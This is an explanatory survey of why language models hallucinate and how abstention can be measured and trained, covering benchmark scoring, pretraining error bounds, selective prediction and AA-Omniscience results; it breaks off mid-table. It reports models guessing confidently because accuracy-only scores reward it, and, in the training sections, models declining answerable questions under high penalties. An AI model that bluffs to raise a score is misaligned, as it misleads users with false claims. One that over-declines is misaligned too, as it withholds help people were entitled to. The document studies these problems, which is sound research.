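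Kalai and colleagues also told the two models to make their best guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then declined only 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. It answered about another 62% of the questions but gained less than 6 percentage points in accuracy. Roughly one in eleven of the additional answers was right, so abstaining had avoided a great many wrong answers while losing few right ones.

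To find out how common accuracy scoring is, the researchers examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine grade each response as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions.

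The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. An admission of ignorance might earn 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply that contains factual errors can earn 5 or 6 under the grading instructions. The survey covers only prominent leaderboards. One of them, Stanford's HELM, belongs to a much larger collection that includes some tests on which "I don't know" can be the correct answer.

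Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their results, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure false claims. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues think a few extra tests of truthfulness won't change much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses, because developers use those scores to choose data, methods and models. They infer this from developers' incentives and didn't train models under different scoring rules to see how much the rules change behavior.

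### Errors that come from pretraining

Scoring can explain why models keep guessing, but Kalai and colleagues trace the first false statements to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They proved that pretraining produces errors even if every statement in the collection is true.

The proof turns a language model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and false. Take a set of plausible texts, some valid and some false, and call a text valid if the model's probability of producing it is above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of false texts. Then test this classifier on an equal mix of valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training data, and false ones picked at random. The theorem states:

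error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of false texts) − δ

The error rate here is the share of all the model's outputs that are false. "I don't know" counts as a valid output, so this is not the per-claim error rate.

The classifier can fail in two ways, and each implies that the model produces falsehoods. If the classifier accepts a false text, the model must produce that text with a probability above the cutoff, which is at least twice the text's share of the classifier's test. If the classifier rejects a valid text, the model's probability for that text is below the cutoff. The model should generate texts from below the cutoff about as often as they occur in the training data. But few of those texts are valid, and the model gives each only a tiny probability, so most of what it generates from below the cutoff must be false.

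The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cutoff and their total probability in the training data. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, which concerns the probability of producing a text, not stated confidence. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. In a talk on the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala roughly summarized the theorem as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate".

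The researchers derived a more specific bound for facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. With at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, minus some correction terms. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For a billion training examples, the corrections for the number of possible dates and for sample size come to about one percentage point.

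Alan Turing devised a method that uses the number of items appearing only once in a sample to estimate what the sample has missed. If many items appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. The share of birthdays that appear only once in the training data therefore estimates how often the model will be asked for a birthday it has never seen, and any date it then gives will almost certainly be wrong.

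Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve this. Writers use those words for facts they don't know, and a model that imitates them will say "I don't know" about as often as they did, regardless of which facts it has failed to learn. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a simple model of this kind, which memorizes every fact it has seen. On the rest, it abstains at the same rate as the writers and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is close to the lower bound, so the bound can't be raised much.

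The bound implies little about facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get those wrong. It also doesn't explain why models invent references to books and articles, since most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from a poor model, one that stores titles less reliably than a database would. They cite a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirmed the predicted relationship between errors, calibration and facts that appear only once.

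A finished product can still avoid errors. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never asserts a falsehood if the database is correct. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the system doesn't imitate the training text. Developers can also train a pretrained model further so that it declines when unsure, though it then loses this weak kind of calibration.

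### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, which they call an "open rubric". If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1 point, the question would include those scores and an instruction to abstain if the model is less than 50% likely to be right. If errors carry no penalty, the question would include an instruction to make a best guess. A "closed rubric" leaves the rule unstated.

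Several exams for people already work like this. The 2025 version mentions India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and the AMC competitions of the Mathematical Association of America. These exams have penalized wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks, and they state the rule in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such instructions to existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench, instead of building separate hallucination tests.

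*Evaluating large language models for accuracy* reports a February 2026 test of the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (The instructions for rerunning the experiment list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) The paper also tests a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers each question twice, independently, then gives the first answer if it judges the two consistent and abstains otherwise.

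When the penalty was unstated, this consistency check reduced wrong answers in all four models, but also reduced right ones. The shares of right and wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1. The remaining columns give the average score per question at a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right / wrong, penalty unstated | Same, with check | Score, unstated | Unstated, with check | Score, stated | Stated, with check |
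|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for every model. For Gemini, it removed about two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points. By the tie formula, a penalty of only about 0.5 per wrong answer is enough to make the check worthwhile for Gemini, and a smaller penalty is enough for the other three models.

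Simply telling the models about a penalty of 1 also raised their scores. Grok 4 gained about as much from this as from the consistency check, which suggests that it could identify many of its weak answers but gave them anyway when it wasn't told about a penalty.

When the instructions stated that errors carried no penalty, the check slightly increased accuracy (from 71% to 73% for Gemini, for example). Kalai and colleagues conclude that under an open rubric the check helps at every penalty they tried, so developers would have a consistent reason to adopt it. But at zero penalty they used a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers when they disagreed instead of abstaining. At a penalty of 1, the check also improved scores when the models didn't know the scoring rule, so in that case penalizing errors after the fact would have been enough to give developers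 a reason to adopt it.

Results at higher penalties showed that the models were badly overconfident. They abstained more often as the penalty stated in the instructions rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check and would have scored higher by declining every question. The check improved their scores at these penalties too.

The same penalties can be applied to the answers the models gave without knowing the rule. At a penalty of 3, those answers score from about −0.1 for Gemini to −0.9 for Grok. With the check, Gemini rises to about 0.3 and GPT-5 to about zero, while the other two stay negative. At a penalty of 9, all four are negative even with the check, because each is right in fewer than 90% of the answers it gives.

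### Objections to penalties and the replies

People who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how bad a wrong answer would be. A model might therefore do well on tests that state the penalty and still guess freely in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics, which don't state the penalty, are more realistic and could also test whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. But they argue that a model can't reasonably be marked down for misjudging a penalty it wasn't told about, just as students would object to a secret penalty. A stated penalty at least tests whether a model can adjust its caution when asked. The experiment gives some support to both sides. All four models handled a penalty of 1 better when they were told about it, but most users don't state a penalty and so would have got the worse behavior.

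Any fixed penalty is also a value judgment. Wei and colleagues called the choice "somewhat arbitrary", and Kalai and colleagues agree that the right penalty depends on the situation. For example, inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people an elevator can carry. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any penalty above zero. Under the net score, which AA-Omniscience uses as its main index, a 51% chance of being right is enough to justify answering. Kalai and colleagues think that is too low for some uses, though arguably better than the usual threshold of 0%.

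One proposal is to test each model at several penalties for wrong answers, telling it the penalty each time. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best at high penalties and a bold one at low penalties, and no model wins at every penalty unless it is always right. If the penalty is stated, a single model can adjust how often it abstains and may win at every penalty, which makes the exact values less important. This works only if such a model exists. If one model scores higher at a penalty of 1 and another at a penalty of 9, someone still has to decide which penalty matters more.

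Sorting responses into right, wrong and declined also leaves out much of how people express doubt. SimpleQA, for example, asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is marked wrong, because the rules count any contradiction of the correct answer as an error, even a hedged one. The reply gets the same mark as one that states outright that van Dijk scored. Long answers raise a similar problem. Under the simplest version of the rule, a biography with one false date and a biography with twenty both count as a single error.

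Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories are incomplete, but argue that they improve on two because they allow for "I don't know". They would like future tests to give credit for phrases such as "I would guess". They note that asking models to attach a probability to every claim could lead to strange conversation, such as a model saying it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. With a stated confidence threshold, a model can instead look for the most useful answer that meets it, such as "sometime in autumn".

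## Selective prediction: deciding when to answer

Selective prediction means letting a system decline the cases it is likely to get wrong. Engineers first studied it as the "reject option" for machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered designing such a machine to minimize either the expected penalty, given a penalty for each outcome, or the error rate for a given share of rejected characters.

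*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) restates Chow's rule, in which the machine estimates the probability of each possible reading, picks the most likely one, and rejects the character if that probability is below a threshold. With the scoring rules from the previous section, the threshold is L/(1 + L). Chow proved in 1970 that no other rule gives a lower error rate for the same share of rejections. The rule rejects the cases most likely to be wrong, so accepting one of them and rejecting another case instead cannot reduce the expected number of errors.

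The proof assumes exact probabilities, but real systems only estimate them. Fumera and colleagues showed that a single threshold may then not give the best result. If a classifier's probability estimates are too high for one kind of case and too low for another, each kind needs its own threshold. They tried this on images of English farmland, with a separate threshold for each of five types of field, and got higher accuracy than Chow's rule at the same rejection rates. However, they set the thresholds on the same pixels they used for testing, which favors the rule with more thresholds to adjust.

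El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the reject option a general form. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g), in which f gives an answer for every case x, and g(x) is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it declines. Its two main characteristics are:

coverage = average of g(x)

risk = average of [loss × g(x)] ÷ coverage

If an error has a loss of 1 and a correct answer a loss of 0, the risk, which later papers call selective risk, is the per-claim error rate.

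El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked when a system can be guaranteed never to err without declining every question. Suppose the true rule is one of a finite list of candidates and the training examples contain no mistakes. The system can keep every candidate that fits the examples and answer only when all of them agree. It then makes no errors, and the coverage it can guarantee approaches 100% as examples accumulate. With an infinite list there may be no such guarantee, and in the worst case the system has to decline every question. Neither assumption is realistic for a language model, so its developers have to accept some errors. They can set a maximum error rate, such as 2%, and look for the policy that answers the most questions within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts this goal with Chow's cost-based one.

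### A curve from ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives a confidence for each answer. The table lists the answers from most to least confident. Each row shows what happens if the model gives that answer and all those above it, and withholds the rest.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Per-claim error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
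| 97% | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 96% | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 94% | right | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 92% | wrong | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 88% | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 85% | right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 80% | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 75% | right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 70% | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve generally rises with coverage, but it dips whenever the next answer is correct, so answering 70% of the questions here gives a lower error rate than answering 50%.

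The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. For a finite set of answers, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes the area from the error rates for the single most confident answer, the two most confident, and so on. The ten error rates in the table average 12.8%. The area would have been 6.5% if the three wrong answers had come last, and 63% if they had come first. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that declining at random gives a flat line at the overall error rate, so the area here would be 30%.

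In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that this area gives too much weight to confident errors. An error in the top row counts toward all ten error rates, including those calculated from very few answers, so it adds 29 percentage points to the area, while an error in the bottom row adds one. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the wrong answers by all questions instead of by answers given. The top error then counts ten times as much as the bottom one, and the area for the ten answers is 10%. In their tests of 13 confidence measures, this change altered the ranking of the measures on five of six data sets. They still recommend per-claim error for telling someone how much to trust an answer the system has already given.

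### Ranking and stated percentages

The ten answers have an average confidence of 88%, but only 70% of them are right. Subtracting 18 percentage points from every confidence would bring the average down to 70% but leave the curve unchanged, because the answers would stay in the same order. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) accordingly treats a selective classifier's performance as something that depends only on how well its confidence score ranks cases by their chance of being correct.

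A common measure of this ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The ten answers form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer ranks higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that if two models are equally accurate, one model's risk-coverage curve is better throughout exactly when its ROC curve is. The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. If the models differ in accuracy, the AUROC can mislead, because it doesn't measure how many answers were right.

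Once someone chooses a threshold in advance, the stated percentages determine where the model falls on the curve set by its ranking. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Using its original percentages, it gives eight answers, six right and two wrong, and scores zero. Using the lowered percentages, it gives four answers, all right, and scores 4, the best possible result for this ranking.

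A system can be good at ranking its answers by confidence but poor at stating accurate probabilities. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the AUROC for the steps in a chain of reasoning rose slightly, from 0.73 at the first step to 0.76 at the third, although the stated probabilities were least accurate at the third. Another method in the same comparison was right about 52% of the time at every level of coverage, so declining its least confident answers did not improve its accuracy.

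### How declining can close the gap with a specialist

In the one-field example, the model gets 92 answers right and 8 wrong, while the specialist gets 88 right and 2 wrong. If the model declines its ten least confident answers and six of them were wrong, it matches her score. If seven were wrong, it is left with 89 right and 1 wrong, and beats her on both accuracy and per-claim error. Declining answers adds nothing to the model's knowledge, so its higher error rate came entirely from answering every question.

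This requires the model to be generally less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. For seven of its eight wrong answers to be among its ten least confident, the model needs an AUROC of at least 0.85, and about 0.92 if the order is otherwise random. A model that ranked its answers less well would have to decline more questions to reach the same error rate, and might then give fewer right answers than the specialist.

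### Where confidence comes from

A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each. Averaging or multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a confidence score without running the model again. Many companies don't give users access to these probabilities, though.

Another method is to ask the model whether its proposed answer is true and use the probability it gives to "True" as the measure of confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared this kind of self-checking with average token probability at equal coverage, and the best measure depended on the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen-7B's error rate when it answered 80% of the questions was 36.9% with average token probability and 27.1% with self-checking. With errors limited to 10%, self-checking raised coverage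 from 1% to 46%. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, self-checking lowered the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and the total probability of the answer did better, at 37.5%.

A user can also simply ask for a percentage, which works with any chatbot, although models often state percentages that are too high.

The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment relies on agreement between repeated answers. It misses some errors because a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time. *Getting MoRE out of Mixture of Language Model Reasoning Experts* (2023) looked for agreement among four versions of one model, each prompted for a different kind of question. A small classifier used this agreement, along with each version's confidence and the type of question, to choose an answer or abstain. Its choices were right 57.6% of the time across 12 test sets,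 compared with 49.6% for the best single version.

Developers can also train a separate model, called a selector, on graded examples to select which answers to release, or they can train the answering model itself to decline.

### Training a model to decline

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by rewarding some of its responses more than others. For questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing just as accuracy scoring does. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, changed the reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer, and called the method Reinforced Hesitation.

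In the first test, each question stated a penalty of between 1 and 100 points for an error. Eleven leading models typically declined fewer than 1% of questions in mathematics, medicine and science, an even weaker response than in the *Nature* experiment.

Training had a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard problems from the mathematics test MATH, each with a different penalty. The copy trained without a penalty got 11.4% of the problems wrong and declined almost none. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 got 2.75% wrong and declined 34%. Its per-claim accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 88.6% for the copy trained without a penalty.

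To see whether the copies declined the right problems, Mohamadi and colleagues checked how the no-penalty copy did on the declined problems. That copy answered 88.5% of all 2,538 problems correctly. The last column of the table gives the penalty at which answering the declined problems would score the same as declining them.

| Training penalty | Problems declined | No-penalty copy right | No-penalty copy wrong | Break-even penalty |
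|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 33.6% | 65.1% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 41.4% | 57.7% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 321 | 54.8% | 44.6% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 878 | 75.2% | 24.6% | 3.1 |

At a penalty of 1, the declined problems were far harder than average. At a penalty of 10, the no-penalty copy could solve three quarters of the declined problems, so the cautious copy gave up about three right answers for each wrong one it avoided. That trade is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is 10 points, but not if it is 2.

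Results were weaker on medical exam questions, which depend more on knowledge. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, got 50% of them right without a penalty. With a penalty of 1, it declined about half of the questions, but the no-penalty copy got 38% of the declined questions right, not far below its overall 50%. To reach 87% per-claim accuracy, the model had to decline 93% of the questions.

Each of these copies has a fixed level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on questions that stated different penalties, so that it could adjust its caution to each. The share of problems it declined changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 for the separate copies. This is a problem for the proposal to test one model at several stated penalties and expect it to do well at all of them.

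### Prompting a model to decline

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to get similar behavior without training. They prompted models to state their confidence, gave them five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, and told them the scores: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 70%. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers then made it give its best guess to see whether it would have been right.

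The I-CALM paper tested three models on PopQA, a set of factual questions with many obscure subjects. It set the other methods' thresholds so that they answered the same share of questions as I-CALM, which kept any method from scoring better just by declining more often.

| Model | Coverage | Error, stated confidence | Error, token probability | Error, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32.3% | not available | 35.5% |
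| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 33.0% | not available | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 57.1% | 60.5% | 51.5% |

Without special instructions, all three models answered nearly everything, with error rates of 53%, 44% and 68%. All three did better with I-CALM. But at equal coverage, I-CALM was slightly worse than a simple threshold on stated confidence for GPT-5 mini, about the same for Gemini and clearly better only for Llama. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% in abstention quality, the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Most of that average comes from Llama, which improved by 78%, while GPT-5 mini got 8% worse.

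Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini was right on 64% of the questions it chose to answer. When it was forced to guess on the questions it had declined, it was right on about one in five. It could therefore tell many of its weak answers from its strong ones. But the models did not follow the announced scores closely. In a version of the prompt without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini answer only when it was more than 99% sure, yet about 42% of its answers were still wrong.

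### Thresholds that fail on new questions

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared a trained selector with a simpler filter. Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions from memory, and each method decided which of those answers to release. The filter used the model's own probability that its answer was true, while the selector had learned from 8,000 graded answers to other questions. Terven and colleagues adjusted both methods' probabilities to match results on 500 more TriviaQA questions, then applied thresholds of 65% and 85%.

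Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector raised coverage from the filter's 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among all released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Nearly all of the gain in coverage came from the higher threshold, where the filter released only two answers. The lower threshold gives a fairer comparison because both methods released about 40% of the answers. There, the selector's error rate was 16.2% and the filter's was 23.0%. This shows that the selector ranked the answers better, as does its AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the filter.

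The filter's results also show how much its probabilities matter, even when the ranking of answers stays the same. With its original probabilities, the filter released 71% of the answers, and 36% of those were wrong, so it scored worse than if it had declined everything. Adjusting the probabilities kept the answers in the same order but cut the share released to 20% and made the score positive.

The adjustment didn't carry over to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. At the 65% threshold, at most 35% of the selector's answers should have been wrong, but 46% were. At the 85% threshold, 34% were wrong instead of at most 15%. The selector still ranked answers better than the filter, but it scored slightly below the zero it would have earned by always abstaining. Some of these errors came from the grading, which accepted only listed wordings. A person checked 62 responses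 that the grader had marked wrong across the two tests and found that 40 were right. Correcting these grades left the selector's lead on TriviaQA almost unchanged and brought its NQ-Open score too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than abstaining.

Policies for declining sometimes work on new kinds of questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained medical models on short recall questions and also tested them on longer patient descriptions from a different exam. On the longer questions, the model with a penalty of 5 got 86% of its answers right, almost the same as on the recall questions, but it answered only 6% of them. Still, a threshold chosen on trivia is weak evidence of how often a model will be wrong on law or medicine, so developers need graded questions from the field where they plan to use the model.

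### Comparing a person with a curve

A model that gives a confidence for every answer yields a curve of error rate against coverage, but a person who takes a test once yields a single point. The two can be compared by reading the model's error rate off the curve at the person's coverage. If the model's error rate is lower, it can answer as many questions as the person with fewer errors, so it is also more accurate. If it is higher, the person does better on both measures at that coverage. Another way to compare them is to find how many questions the model can answer without exceeding the person's error rate.

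The model's threshold for answering should be chosen using questions outside the test. The person decided what to skip without seeing the answer key, so choosing the model's best threshold after grading would give it an unfair advantage. If the model declined some questions, its curve can't extend to higher coverage without its best guesses on them, which Zong and colleagues obtained.

A person's coverage and error rate also depend on the rules they answer under. The Haifa students, for example, had a 53% error rate when they had to answer everything from memory. When they could skip questions, those facing a penalty of 1 had a 24% error rate at about 50% coverage, and those facing a penalty of 10 had a 12% error rate at about 43% coverage. These results give a rough human curve, and a model could do better than the students at one point on it and worse at another.

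One point for each side is sometimes enough to settle a comparison. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) quotes results for nine human experts and an AI system, PaperQA2, on questions about scientific papers. The experts had an accuracy of 67.7% and a per-claim accuracy of 73.8%, so they answered about 92% of the questions. PaperQA2 had an accuracy of 66.0% and a per-claim accuracy of 85.2%, so it answered about 77%. To match the experts' coverage, it would have to answer another 14% of the questions. If more than about one in eight of those answers were right, it would beat the experts on both measures. But the experts' figures have margins of 10 to 12 percentage points either way, so the 1.7-point difference in accuracy means little, and the 11.4-point difference in per-claim accuracy is only slightly larger than its margin.

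## What penalized knowledge tests show about current models

Since November 2025, AA-Omniscience has measured how many hard factual questions leading language models answer correctly, and how many they answer wrongly when they could have declined. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built the test. The company adds results as developers release new models.

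### How the test works

The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains. Jackson and colleagues used a software agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 to write them from authoritative publications. The agent then revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or that depended on one source text. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the agent revised it to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about the exact date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation.

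Models answer from memory, without search tools or documents. They are told to give only the answer, or to say that they don't know it, because that is better than getting it wrong. They aren't told that a wrong answer loses a point, so each model has to set its own confidence threshold for answering.

A second model, originally Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is less exact than the question requires, and "28.0" is incorrect. Partially correct answers neither earn nor lose points, so a model can't raise its score with vague answers.

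Hedged guesses also score zero. Asked who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, a model might reply, "I don't know, but it could have been Carl Ginet or Alvin Goldman." The right answer is Ginet, but the grader treats the reply as not attempted. SimpleQA's rules are stricter and count a hedged answer as an error if it contradicts the right one.

### Converting the hallucination rate to per-claim error

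Jackson and colleagues report accuracy, the net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which they first called the Omniscience Index) and a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + declined)

The hallucination rate shows how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to get a question right. It is easy to confuse with per-claim error, which divides the same number of wrong answers by the number of answers given.

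Paul never declined a question in the 100-question quiz, so his hallucination rate is 100%, although his per-claim error is 30%. Nora gave 3 wrong answers and declined 40 questions, so her hallucination rate is 3 out of 43, or 7%, and her per-claim error is 5%.

With accuracy A and hallucination rate H, the conversion takes two steps:

wrong answers as a share of all questions = H × (1 − A)

per-claim error = H × (1 − A) ÷ [A + H × (1 − A)]

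The share of wrong answers also equals accuracy minus the net score, so any two of the three published measures determine the third. The second formula leaves out partially correct answers. Counting them as answers given would lower per-claim error somewhat.

An article from early 2026, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, wrongly defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. It gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't be shares of the same total because they add up to 142%. Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't get right, or about 40% of all questions. Wrong answers made up about 43% of the answers it gave.

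### Results on the first version

At launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 had a net score of about −10 because it guessed so often. Jackson and colleagues noted when they announced the test that several of the most accurate models missed the top of the index because they guessed when they should have declined to answer.

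The table shows results on the first version for models released between 2025 and September 2026. The last two columns and the entries marked with an asterisk are calculated. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, of all questions | Per-claim error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | −6* | 22% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | −10* | 49% | 56% |
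| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 5 | 31% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 13 | 40% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 20 | 37% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46%* | 36% | 26 | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 33 | 22% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73%* | 43 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 63%* | 43 | 22% | 25% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, less than a third of GPT-5's. Yet more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, about the same share as for GPT-5. Haiku declined far more questions, but it could also answer far fewer correctly.

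Gemini 3 Pro knew more than Claude 4.1 Opus but guessed more readily. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it raised the accuracy record by 14 percentage points in late 2025, but its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Its answers were still slightly less likely to be wrong than Claude's because it knew more of them. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a similar improvement on FACTS Parametric, a test of factual knowledge, where Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A model can become more reliable per claim by learning more facts, even if it gets no better at declining to answer.

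Google's next model instead improved by giving fewer wrong answers. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's as 55%. The newer model's hallucination rate was 50%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro had answered about 39% wrongly, so the number of wrong answers fell by more than 40%.

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives its hallucination rate as 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Jackson and colleagues ranked it third on the index with 20 points, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro with 33 and Opus 4.7 with 26. GPT-5.5's share of right answers was about 2 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and its share of wrong answers was 15 points higher. By the tie formula, Gemini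 scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.13.

Accuracy and net score also had different leaders in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44 points to 43, according to Jackson and colleagues. Fable 5.1 got slightly more questions right than Fable 5 had in August, but its net score was the same, so about half of its additional answers must have been wrong.

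### Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4

Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 in October 2026, with 3,000 questions, half as many as before. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had already published and "saturated" questions, which had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, and most models score lower on version 1.1.

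By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led this version with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It therefore answered about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly. It gave correct or wrong answers to 79 + 12 = 91% of the questions, so its per-claim error was 12 ÷ 91, or about 13%. Its hallucination rate was much higher, at 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%, because the denominator is only the 21% of questions that it did not get fully right.

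Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is more cautious. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58%, a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54 with high reasoning effort. The model therefore answered just under 5% of the questions wrongly (0.11 × 42%). It answered about 63% of the questions in total, so its per-claim error was about 7%, roughly half of Fable 5.2's.

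The next table adds two models from the same article and shows how all four would score if each wrong answer cost more.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Per-claim error | Score at penalty 1 / 3 / 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% | 67 / 43 / −29 |
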